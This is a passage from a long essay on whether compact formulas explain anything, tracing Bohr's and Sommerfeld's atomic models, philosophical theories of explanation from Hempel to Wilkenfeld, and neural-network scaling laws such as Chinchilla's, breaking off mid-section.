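Success of that kind could mislead. In 1912 John William Nicholson had used a similar model, with rings of electrons around a small nucleus and whole multiples of Planck's constant, to explain unidentified lines in the spectra of nebulae and the Sun's outer atmosphere. Bohr called the agreement with the observed lines excellent. But Nicholson had attributed the lines to hypothetical elements that do not exist. They come from ordinary elements, such as oxygen and iron, that have lost electrons.

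### Helium lines credited to hydrogen

Bohr's model soon faced a harder test, which was to explain strange lines in the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis. Williamina Fleming, who analysed photographic plates at the Harvard College Observatory, found the lines in the 1890s. They are named after her director, Edward Pickering, who announced them in 1896, but McEachern and Friedrich (2024) trace the discovery to Fleming in *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model*.

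Balmer's formula fits the Pickering lines if m can be a half-integer. Setting m to 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 gives 5413, 4543 and 4201 Å, all within about 2 Å of the observed lines. Astronomers attributed the lines to hydrogen in some unusual state, and Bohr's letter to *Nature*, *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913), gives this numerical relation as their reason. The formula was an excellent summary because it covered a whole new series without a new constant.

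In Bohr's model there is no orbit number 3½. But a helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, and helium that has lost one of its two electrons is otherwise just like hydrogen. Doubling the charge of the nucleus doubles the force on the electron. The e⁴ in the formula becomes 4e⁴, so R becomes 4R. For drops to the fourth orbit,

1/λ = 4R × (1/4² − 1/n²) = R × (1/2² − 1/(n/2)²)

The right-hand side is Balmer's formula with half-integers allowed. Odd values of n give the Pickering lines, and even values give lines at the same wavelengths as hydrogen's. The two accounts used the same equation, so they had to fit the wavelengths equally well.

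Spectroscopists could, however, change the gas in the tube. In 1912 Alfred Fowler had produced the lines in a mixture of hydrogen and helium, but not in hydrogen alone. He had also found other lines, including one at 4686 Å that seemed to belong to a second hydrogen series that Rydberg had predicted. Nobody had yet seen these lines in pure helium. Bohr suggested that ordinary discharges were too weak to remove both electrons from a helium atom, which has to happen before the nucleus can capture one and emit the lines. Evan Evans, in Rutherford's laboratory, then obtained the 4686 Å line from helium with no trace of hydrogen.

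Fowler was not convinced, because the wavelengths did not quite agree with Bohr's prediction. If Bohr was right, the constant for the new lines should be exactly four times hydrogen's. The American Institute of Physics history page *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr’s model* gives the measured ratio as 4.0016. The difference of one part in 2,500, or about 2 Å at 4686 Å, was far too large to be a measurement error.

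Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. In fact it moves slightly, as the Sun does in Newton's corrected form of Kepler's third law. For a nucleus of mass M at a distance a, the electron's own circle has a radius of only aM/(m + M). At f turns per second, keeping it in that circle takes a force of

4π²f² × m × aM/(m + M)

This is the force for a fixed nucleus, except that m has become

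μ = mM/(m + M) = m/(1 + m/M)

which physicists call the reduced mass. The angular momentum of the pair changes in the same way, so μ replaces m throughout the derivation, and R is slightly smaller for a light nucleus than for a heavy one. A hydrogen nucleus has 1,836 times the mass of an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio of the two constants is

4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163

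Fowler accepted this in print. A supporter of the hydrogen explanation could also have matched the measurements by giving the Pickering lines a separate constant, 0.04 percent larger than usual. But that number would have come from the lines it was meant to explain, just as Blagg's correction curve came from the planets. Bohr's correction used only the particles' masses and the mechanics of two bodies. Physicists had measured the masses in other ways, and Bohr had to include the mechanics once someone had pointed it out. If the ratio had been 4.0030 or 3.9984, he would have had nothing to adjust. According to AIP, when Albert Einstein heard of the result, he said, "The theory of Bohr must then be right."

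The argument depended on good measurements. AIP also works out the ratio from the wavelengths that Pickering published in 1897. One column of his figures gives 4.00101 and the other 4.00011. The second would have favored Bohr's uncorrected formula over the corrected one.

The correction also predicted that helium's even-numbered lines would lie about 2 Å from hydrogen's, not exactly on top of them as the half-integer formula implied. Evans wrote in late 1914 that their absence would immediately show the theory to be wrong, and he found them where Bohr had said they would be. Fowler reversed the calculation, using the spectra to calculate the mass of the hydrogen nucleus as 1836 ± 12 electron masses. A heavier form of hydrogen would also have slightly shifted lines, and Kragh describes how this idea guided Harold Urey and two colleagues to discover deuterium, or hydrogen of mass 2, in 1932.

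All this is strong evidence that the lines belong to ionised helium and that R depends on the masses and charges in the way Bohr said, but weaker evidence that the orbits are circular. Fowler noted that the theory had not explained the lines of ordinary helium, which has both its electrons, and it never did explain them.

### Sommerfeld's ellipses

Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that hydrogen's red line is two lines very close together. Bohr's formula gives only one. Sommerfeld explained this fine structure in 1916 by letting the electron move in ellipses as well as circles and accounting for relativity.

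An electron in an ellipse moves in and out as well as round, so Sommerfeld used two conditions:

∮ p_φ dφ = n_φ h and ∮ p_r dr = n_r h

Here p_φ is the electron's angular momentum, p_r is its momentum towards or away from the nucleus, and each integral adds up the momentum over one full cycle of the motion. The first condition is Bohr's. In Newton's mechanics, the second condition adds orbits but no new energies, because the energy depends only on the sum n = n_r + n_φ. A circle and a long thin ellipse with the same n therefore have the same energy, and the red line does not split.

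Relativity separates them. An electron in a thin ellipse passes close to the nucleus, where it moves faster and its mass increases. The ellipse then slowly turns, so that the path looks like a rosette, and the energy changes slightly. Sommerfeld's result, for a nucleus of charge Ze, was

E = mc² / √(1 + α²Z²/(n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²))²)

where α is 2πe²/(hc), or about 1/137. This is the fine-structure constant that Wyler later tried to derive, and its name comes from this problem. For hydrogen, the formula is very nearly

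E = mc² − (Rhc/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²) × (n/n_φ − 3/4)]

The first term is the electron's rest energy, the next is Bohr's energy, and the part with α² is the correction. At n = 2, n_φ can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by Rhc × α²/16. This difference splits the red line by about 0.16 Å.

Like Bohr's reduced mass, this correction had no adjustable constant, but it accounted for a much smaller effect. Friedrich Paschen tested it on ionised helium, where the energy levels split 16 times as far apart as in hydrogen. He had been sceptical, but AIP reports that the results persuaded him that relativity was correct.

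The agreement was less complete than people later remembered. Sommerfeld's formula gives the energies, but predicting a spectrum also requires rules for which drops occur and how bright each line is. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, notes that physicists considered six versions of the theory with different rules between 1916 and 1926, and none fitted perfectly. Most of these physicists ignored the discrepancies or explained them away. In February 1925 Werner Heisenberg still wrote that "the hydrogen atom is in good shape".

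Within a year Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger had replaced the old theory with quantum mechanics, in which an electron has no definite path. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit had also proposed that every electron has spin, a fixed angular momentum of its own. In 1928 Paul Dirac combined quantum mechanics with relativity in an equation for the electron, and that year Charles Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist) and Walter Gordon solved it for hydrogen. They got Sommerfeld's formula, with n_φ replaced by j + ½, where j is the electron's total angular momentum, including spin. Since j can be ½, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, j + ½ takes the same whole-number values as n_φ.

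Much of what Sommerfeld had described was therefore false. There are no ellipses and nothing that turns like a rosette. His electron had no spin, which physicists now give as the cause of the splitting. His count of states was wrong as well, because Dirac's theory has two different states at the lower of the two energies for n = 2, where Sommerfeld had a single ellipse. (In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that those two states differ slightly in energy after all, so neither theory's formula is quite exact.)

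### Why the wrong orbits gave the right formula

Many physicists have put Sommerfeld's success down to luck. Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". Schrödinger had a particular reason to agree, because the relativistic wave equation he tried in 1925, for an electron without spin, gave the wrong fine structure, so he never published it. Barley, Ruffing and Suslov, in a 2026 review of the old quantum theory, show that the difference arises because all three theories lead to nearly the same formula, but with a different number in place of n_φ.

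| Theory | Number in place of n_φ | Its values at n = 2 | Splitting at n = 2, relative to Sommerfeld's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld, 1916 | n_φ | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Waves without spin, 1925 | l + ½ | ½ and 3/2 | 8/3 |
| Dirac, 1928 | j + ½ | 1 and 2 | 1 |

In the second row, l is the angular momentum of the electron's motion around the nucleus, and can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. Treating the electron as a wave adds a half to l. Spin then adds or subtracts another half, which makes the number whole again. Sommerfeld left out both halves. If he had included only the half from the wave treatment, his splitting would have been nearly three times too large.

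In 1968, Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam argued on these grounds that two errors had cancelled. Stefan Keppeler supported their argument in 2003 with a detailed calculation, using a method partway between classical and quantum mechanics. He concluded that the two contributions "accidentally cancel each other".

Vickers disagrees. He begins with the simpler theory without relativity, where adding the missing halves to Sommerfeld's two conditions leaves the energies unchanged, because the halves add up to one and only relabel n. So in that case there is no error to cancel. With relativity, he argues, one cannot treat spin as a separate ingredient, because Dirac's equation does not work without it. *Uniqueness of spin 1/2* (Petrov, 2026) reports that Dirac was looking for an equation for a particle with no spin, and was surprised to find that he had described one with spin ½.

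Vickers argues that the turning of the ellipse in Sommerfeld's theory plays the same role as spin in Dirac's. Each follows from making the mechanics relativistic, and each changes the angular momentum by the amount needed to conserve it. He relies on Lawrence Biedenharn, who showed in 1983 that the change of viewpoint that makes Sommerfeld's ellipse stop turning has an exact counterpart in Dirac's theory. So the part of the derivation that produced the formula survived, and the picture of an orbiting electron was mostly unnecessary. Vickers still thinks that Sommerfeld's success should have made physicists somewhat more confident in the orbits, though it should have raised their confidence in the mathematics much more.

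Sommerfeld did not hit on a complicated formula by chance, since much of his mathematics reappears in the later theory. Barley and colleagues add that rules like his, once corrected for waves, give the exact energies for this kind of force. But Vickers's argument does not rule out luck entirely. In the relativistic formula, n_φ also appears by itself under a square root, so a missing half there cannot be absorbed into n. The second row of the table shows the effect on the result.

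That row also describes a real particle, the pion, which has no spin. A negatively charged pion can briefly take an electron's place in an atom, and apart from the effects of nuclear forces, its energies follow the version with l + ½. Sommerfeld's derivation uses only the particle's mass and charge, so it would give whole numbers for a pion too, and therefore the wrong splitting. His formula was right for electrons because they have spin, which his derivation did not include.

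A formula can therefore fit exactly, have a derivation and no adjustable constants, and still rest on the wrong mechanism. Hydrogen's energy levels could not have revealed the error, because both theories give the same ones. The orbit theory failed for neutral helium and for how magnetic fields split spectral lines. Bohr thought the precision of the fit had been part of the trouble. He wrote to the Swedish physicist Carl Oseen in January 1926 that if the match with hydrogen had been only approximate, "we should not have been tempted to apply mechanics as crudely" as they had.

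## The dispute over whether a compact summary explains, since 1948

Philosophers have disagreed since 1948 about what Newton's and Bohr's derivations added to the formulas of Kepler and Balmer, and about whether the formulas explained anything before the derivations existed.

### Deriving events from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) proposed that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and facts about the particular case. Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, then rises because mercury expands more than glass. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand when heated and how slowly heat passes through glass. The particular facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water.

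Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include a law that the derivation needs, be testable, and be true. They were willing to call this causal explanation, but by causes they meant only conditions that a law connects with the event. They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether one already knows that the event happened.

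On this account, an empirical formula can explain its instances, provided it is a law. Carnap (1966), in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, described two levels of explanation, in which empirical laws explain observed facts and theoretical laws explain empirical laws. Kepler's third law would then explain why Mars takes 687 days to orbit the Sun, and Newton's theory would explain Kepler's third law.

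The paper had little influence at first. Wesley Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, knew of only one major critical article from those years. The best-known objection came from Sylvain Bromberger in the 1960s. A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 17.3 metres long when the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Anyone who knows the Sun's angle and that light travels in straight lines can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Both derivations meet the paper's four conditions, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Barometers raise a similar problem, because a reading can be used to predict a storm but does not explain it.

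Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the direction of explanation depends on the context. He told a story about a tower built to a certain height so that its shadow would reach a certain spot, and argued that in this case the shadow does explain the height. But surely the builder's intention explains the height, and it came before the tower, so the story does little to show that effects can explain their causes.

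Hempel and Oppenheim had themselves noted another difficulty in a footnote. Kepler's laws can be combined with Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, to make one stronger statement. Deriving Kepler's laws from that statement does not explain them, whereas deriving them from Newton's laws does. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say exactly what the difference was, so they limited their formal definition to explanations of particular events.

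### Hempel on Balmer's formula

Hempel's textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) uses Balmer's formula to discuss how evidence supports a law. Balmer had fitted the formula to four lines, and by the 1960s spectroscopists had measured 35 lines of the series, all of which agreed well with it. Hempel asked whether the formula would have had less support if Balmer had written it only after all 35 lines were known. One could argue that it would, because someone can always construct a formula to fit a finite set of data.

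Hempel gave two replies. The first was that the formula is strikingly simple, unlike one contrived to pass through 35 points. The second was that, logically, the support that data give a formula should depend on the formula and the data, not on which came first.

Counting bits suggests that he was right about 35 lines but that the order matters more with four. A formula that gives 34 wavelengths once one is known saves hundreds of bits, and searching through a million rival formulas would offset only 20 of them. Balmer's formula saved almost nothing on his four lines, so his readers needed the later lines to rule out a lucky choice.

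Hempel added that a theory can also support a law if it implies the law and has evidence of its own. Balmer's formula gained this kind of support in 1913, when Bohr derived it using ideas of Planck and Einstein that rested on evidence other than spectral lines. Such support is less secure than it looks, since Bohr's orbits turned out not to exist. But by then the formula had enough direct evidence that it didn't need this support.

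### Silver coins and green emeralds

The deductive account must distinguish laws from other true generalisations. Hempel and Oppenheim imagined a basket that contains only red apples. "Every apple in the basket is red" is true and general, but it does not explain why any apple in it is red. They considered ruling out statements that mention a particular object, such as the basket. But if "ferple" is defined to mean either an apple in that basket or a sample of ferric oxide, which is red, then "Everything ferple is red" mentions no particular object and is still not a law. They concluded that a law may contain only "purely qualitative" terms, and admitted that they could not define these precisely.

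They credited the underlying point to Nelson Goodman, who developed it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Laws, unlike accidental generalisations, support claims about cases that never occurred. The law that butter melts at 150°F implies that a piece of butter would have melted if someone had heated it to that temperature. The earlier example of the silver coins, which is Goodman's, supports no such claim, because putting a penny in his pocket would not have made it silver.

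This describes the difference well but is hard to use as a test, because one must already know which generalisations are laws to know what would have happened to the penny. Hempel accepted that a generalisation's ability to support claims about what would have happened is a sign that it is a law. But he would not use this to define a law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, because such claims present "notorious philosophical difficulties".

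Goodman then made the problem worse by defining a new word, "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for emeralds that nobody examines before the date, the first hypothesis implies that they are green and the second that they are blue. Whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the date alone is not a good reason to reject "grue". In a language that had "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", as basic words, the definition of "green" would need a date.

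Goodman answered that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. This describes which words people rely on but does not explain why those predictions should keep succeeding, and philosophers still have no agreed criterion for which words to use in predictions.

Balmer's and Rydberg's general formulas are a less contrived example. They agree on every line Balmer knew, and neither contains an odd term. Balmer's is slightly shorter, but it was wrong.

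### Lewis's best summary of everything

David Lewis gave compression a much larger role. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), building on John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, he considered all the ways to organise truths about the world into systems of axioms and their consequences. Such systems can be simple but leave most things out, or informative but very long. On his account, the laws of nature are the generalisations that follow from the system that best balances simplicity and informativeness, which he called strength. This is close to choosing the system with the shortest total description length, with the entire history of the universe as the data.

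Goodman's generalisation about the coins in his pocket is easy to exclude on this account, because it would make the system longer and add almost no information. The Titius–Bode law is excluded because it is false. But even if Neptune had been at the distance the law predicts, the law might still have been excluded, however well it summarised the data, because it covers only a handful of distances in one planetary system.

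The usual objection is that simplicity depends on the language. For any complicated theory, one can invent a predicate, F, that applies to everything in a world where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" is then a very short axiom that implies the whole theory. Lewis raised this problem himself in 1983 and answered that the axioms may refer only to natural properties, such as mass and charge. Critics replied that physicists can find out which properties are natural only through the laws they accept, so the best system might not be the one scientists are looking for.

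Another answer, from information theory, is that the choice of language matters less as the data grow. A dictionary of fixed length is enough to translate between any two general-purpose languages, so switching languages changes the length of a description by at most the length of the dictionary. With enough data, that difference is negligible. This helps Lewis, whose data are the whole universe, but not someone with a small table. Kepler's third law saved about 33 bits in 1619 and the Titius–Bode law saved 8 at its best, and a dictionary could easily be longer than either saving.

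*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) restricts the choice of language instead. It requires every formulation of a theory to include a basis of measurable quantities, and measures the theory's complexity by the length of the shortest such formulation. It argues that no practical choice of language can then make a complicated theory look trivial. This requirement rules out F, which nobody could measure, but it is less clear that it rules out "grue", which one could measure with a colour meter and a clock.

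A second objection is more relevant to whether summaries explain. If the motions of the planets are part of what makes Newton's law a law, then the law seems unable to explain those motions without circularity. Barry Loewer replied in 2012 that "explain" has two meanings here. The motions make the law a law, while the law explains each motion by showing how it fits a wider pattern. Marc Lange objected that if the law explains a motion, then whatever makes it a law also helps to explain that motion, so the circle remains. Philosophers are still divided on this, largely along the same lines as on whether laws are summaries at all.

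### What would happen if something changed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers accounts from after about 1990, most of which put causes back at the centre. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argued that an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened on the things that explain it. On this account, the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow from 17.3 to 13.9 metres, but sloping the ground or switching on a floodlight changes the shadow without changing the pole.

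For Woodward, a rule can explain as long as it keeps working under some interventions, even if it is not exact or universal. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is too great, but that rule still explains how far the spring stretches under lighter weights.

The Titius–Bode law does badly by this standard, even for the planets it fits. If Venus were removed, Earth would become the second planet from the Sun, and the law would put it at 0.7 times its present distance, but Earth would actually stay almost exactly where it is.

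One objection is that some explanations do not involve anything that anyone could change. Mathematicians explain why theorems are true, for example, and nobody can intervene on a theorem. Woodward partly allowed for this. He suggested that all explanations answer questions about what would have been different, but that only causal ones do so through interventions. His example of a non-causal explanation was the argument that stable planetary orbits depend on the number of dimensions of space, which no experimenter can alter. Critics can fairly say that this gives little account of non-causal explanation.

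Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, set a stricter standard. He distinguished models that only reproduce a phenomenon from models whose parts correspond to real parts of the thing that produces it. His main example was the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. In them, the flow of potassium depends on the fourth power of a quantity n, which changes with the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted their measurements, and they warned that the equations' success was not evidence for any particular mechanism. Craver concluded that the equations described the pulse very accurately without explaining how the flow changes. The explanation came later, when biologists found that potassium passes through protein channels that open and close. Each channel has four similar parts that respond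 to the voltage, which makes the fourth power look much less arbitrary.

Critics object that good explanations often leave out a mechanism's parts on purpose, and that some have no parts to include. Newton described how strongly the Sun pulls a planet but offered no mechanism for the pull. Craver replies to the first objection that a model may leave out details that make no difference to the outcome. As for the second, he intended the standard for sciences such as neuroscience, where there are parts to find, not for fundamental physics.

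### Understanding as compression

Some philosophers have tied explanation to compactness. In 1974 Michael Friedman took up Hempel and Oppenheim's footnote and argued that science explains by reducing the number of separate facts people have to accept. Joining Kepler's laws to Boyle's achieves no such reduction, because the combined statement is as long as the two laws together. Newton's theory does, because it replaces Kepler's laws, Galileo's law of falling bodies and much else with a few principles. Petersen's *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* puts this idea in terms of data compression, where explaining something means placing it in a pattern that shortens the description.

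Wilkenfeld gives the fullest defence in *Understanding as Compression*, where he argues that understanding consists of compression. In his view, one person understands something better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. He describes a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof word for word so that he could write it quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers a few main ideas and can work out the rest.

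One objection is that some compression brings no understanding. For example, a computer can shorten a proof by noticing that certain symbols repeat. Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about people, who could hardly use such a method, and that the kinds of compression people do find useful usually help them understand. This reply answers the example of the proof, but not that of the barometer. The rule "When the needle falls, expect a storm" is short, accurate and easy to remember, yet it doesn't explain why the storm comes.

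Wilkenfeld accepts that someone can understand an event without knowing its causes. Knowing that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War, for example, lets someone work out that the victim was important and the killers probably foreign, though neither fact concerns what caused the assassination. If a person asks why something happened and means what caused it, only a causal answer will suffice, but Wilkenfeld attributes that to the question being asked. On this view, the barometer rule gives some understanding of storms, and someone who knows about air pressure has more. The position is consistent, but it concedes most of what Woodward wanted, because anyone who hopes to change an outcome is asking about causes.

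Overfitting is awkward for Wilkenfeld's account. When 22 scattered points roughly follow a simple curve, a much more complicated formula may describe them in fewer bits than the curve plus a list of 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated formula then gives a better understanding of those 22 points, but the simple curve gives a better understanding of the wider world because it is more accurate for new points. So his account, too, depends on new cases to separate an accidental fit from a real regularity.

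Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, accept that understanding is linked to compression but deny that they are the same. They imagine a stenographer who copies Tycho Brahe's planetary records in shorthand, which makes the records much shorter but does not advance astronomy. Kepler's laws shorten the same records by using regularities in the planets' motion, while shorthand uses regularities in the way Brahe wrote them down. Only Kepler's laws help to predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding a subject consists in having a mental model of how its parts are related. Compression is a by-product, because people who have such a model need not store what they can use it to predict.

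Queloz and Beckmann use the same reasoning on an old counterexample. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single symbol, ↑, meaning "not both". Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that this makes logic more unified but harder to understand. Queloz and Beckmann point out that "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements grow much more. The list of symbols is shorter, but the total description of ordinary reasoning is longer, so the change is not good compression. This is a convincing answer to Humphreys, but it does not help with the barometer, where the short rule does save bits.

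Other recent authors disagree about how closely compression is tied to understanding. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) treats compression as broadly equivalent to comprehension, and holds that the better a model compresses, the more likely it is to capture the phenomenon. Desmond's search for formulas for the expanding universe gives reason to doubt this when data are limited. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls compression necessary but not sufficient, because the regularities must also hold when conditions vary, which is close to Woodward's requirement.

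Findl, in *Scientific Understanding Without Explanation*, argues that purely descriptive patterns can give understanding even when nobody knows the causes. One of Findl's examples is the early Covid-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which fitted a standard curve to the number of deaths. The example also shows the danger of relying on such patterns, because in April 2020 the model forecast about 60,000 American deaths by early August, and the actual number was over 150,000. The curve assumed that deaths would fall about as quickly as they had risen, and the model did not represent how people were infecting one another.

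### Kepler's and Balmer's formulas under each account

The dispute is about whether successful formulas, such as Kepler's third law, explained anything on their own. Everyone involved accepts that Kepler's law is a useful summary, that it predicts new cases, and that Newton's theory explains more. Nobody thinks the Titius–Bode law explains where the planets are.

| Account | Kepler's third law in 1619 | Balmer's formula in 1885 |
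|---|---|---|
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Explains each planet's period, if a close approximation counts as true | Explains each line, on the same condition |
| Woodward | Explains part of it, since it shows how the period depends on distance | Explains nothing yet, since nobody knew what m was |
| Craver | Describes the periods without explaining them | Describes the lines without explaining them |
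| Wilkenfeld | Gives some understanding, and Newton's theory gives more | Gives some understanding, and Bohr's theory gives more |

The first row includes that condition because Hempel and Oppenheim required laws to be true. They counted Kepler's laws as laws because they follow from broader ones. But Newton's theory implies his corrected formula rather than Kepler's original, so on a strict reading of their account, Kepler's version would explain nothing. Their conditions also allow a derivation in the other direction, from Mars's period to its distance, as in the flagpole problem.

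Woodward treats explanation as a matter of degree. Kepler's formula correctly predicts that if Mars were moved to twice its present distance from the Sun, its year would be 2.8 times as long, or 1,943 days. But it cannot show how a heavier Sun would change the planet's year, as Newton's formula can.

In Balmer's 1885 formula, m was only a whole number that made the arithmetic work. It corresponded to nothing in a tube of hydrogen that anyone could adjust from 3 to 4. In Bohr's theory, m became the number of the orbit the electron drops from, and in quantum mechanics the number of an energy level. Physicists can now use a laser to raise the electron to a chosen level and see which lines the atom emits, so the same formula describes what happens when someone changes m.

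## Scaling laws for neural networks, 2020 to 2026

A scaling law is a formula that gives a neural network's error from its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers chose these formulas because they fit the data, as Kepler and Balmer chose theirs. But people build neural networks, so they can vary the size and the amount of data and measure how the error changes.

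A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Each step multiplies numbers by adjustable constants, called parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero. Large networks have billions of parameters. A language model is a network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During training, a program runs the model on real text and repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The training loss measures how badly the model still predicts.

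Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". A probability of one quarter gives 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, which is the length of the token's codeword in the kind of code described earlier. The loss therefore measures how many bits it takes to state the text for someone who already has the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accordingly describes the process as "training a compressor" in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A scaling law summarises the losses of many such models.

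### A formula for size and data

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A and α describe the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B and β describe the extra loss from having too little text. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

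For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for it. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the two models require roughly the same amount of computation. Hoffmann's team built the smaller one, called it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

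OpenAI reported a stricter test in 2023. Shortly after it began training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. By comparison, the Titius–Bode law failed at Neptune, which is less than twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, the last planet the law had fitted.

### How to divide the computation

Jared Kaplan and colleagues had also found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), that loss falls as a power of model size and of data, but they divided additional computation between the two differently from Hoffmann's team. Kaplan's team estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computation C, while Hoffmann's team put the exponent at about 0.5. With a thousand times as much computation, Kaplan's rule makes the model 155 times as large and uses 6.5 times as much text,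 while an exponent of 0.5 makes both 32 times as large.

Hoffmann's formula implies a rule of this kind. If C = 6ND is fixed, the loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

because at that point a slightly larger model gains exactly as much as the smaller amount of text loses. It follows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.45 with the published constants. Two other methods in the same paper gave 0.50 and 0.49.

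Hoffmann's team suspected that the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team had handled the learning rate badly. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the parameters, and it should shrink towards the end of training. Later work found other causes. Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table holds about half of all the parameters in a model with 8 layers and lists of 512 numbers, but less than half a percent in GPT-3. A count without the table therefore grows proportionally faster than the true size, and Kaplan's models were small enough for this to matter. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's way of counting to Hoffmann's formula at small sizes, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

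Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result with new training runs, then removed its difference from Hoffmann's by counting the computation in the last layer, shortening the warm-up period at the start of training for small models, and tuning the training settings separately for each model size. They found that the factor Hoffmann had proposed to explain the difference was not essential.

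Hoffmann's constants were wrong too. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 runs from a figure in the paper and fitted the same formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37

The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, and the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 runs. An inconsistency in the paper could have revealed the problem. The original constants imply that the best model for Chinchilla's computing budget has about 32 billion parameters and is trained on about 3 trillion tokens, but the team relied on its other two methods and built one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The new constants give 73 billion and 1.34 trillion.

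B is now five times larger, but the predicted loss for Chinchilla has risen only from 1.94 to 1.97 because the changes in the constants largely offset one another. The formula can therefore predict well even when its individual constants are far off, so it is risky to draw conclusions from any one of them.

### Two laws that agree on small runs

Kaplan's formulas had no floor term E, so the loss falls towards zero. Such a formula is hard to distinguish from one with a floor using only small runs. For example, if model size is unlimited and d is the number of training tokens in billions, the law with a floor could be 1.82 + 1.06/d^0.366, which is close to Besiroglu's version, and the law without one could be 2.87/d^0.114.

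| Tokens (billions) | Loss with a floor | Loss without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 1.86 | 1.00 |

The laws agree to within about 0.01 on the first three runs, so repeating those runs would do little to distinguish them. One run at 100 billion tokens would distinguish them, but it would take 25 times as much compute as the largest of the three. Balmer's and Rydberg's general formulas were similarly hard to tell apart.

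Kaplan's team recognised that its formulas for data and for computation contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, so at least one of them must fail before models reach that size.

### Three proposed mechanisms

There are several theories of why the loss follows a power law. Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network approximates a smooth function by dividing the space of possible inputs into small regions. If the data vary in d independent ways, N regions each have a width proportional to N^(−1/d). The error inside a region grows as the square of its width, and the loss as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The value of d can be far smaller than the number of values in each input.

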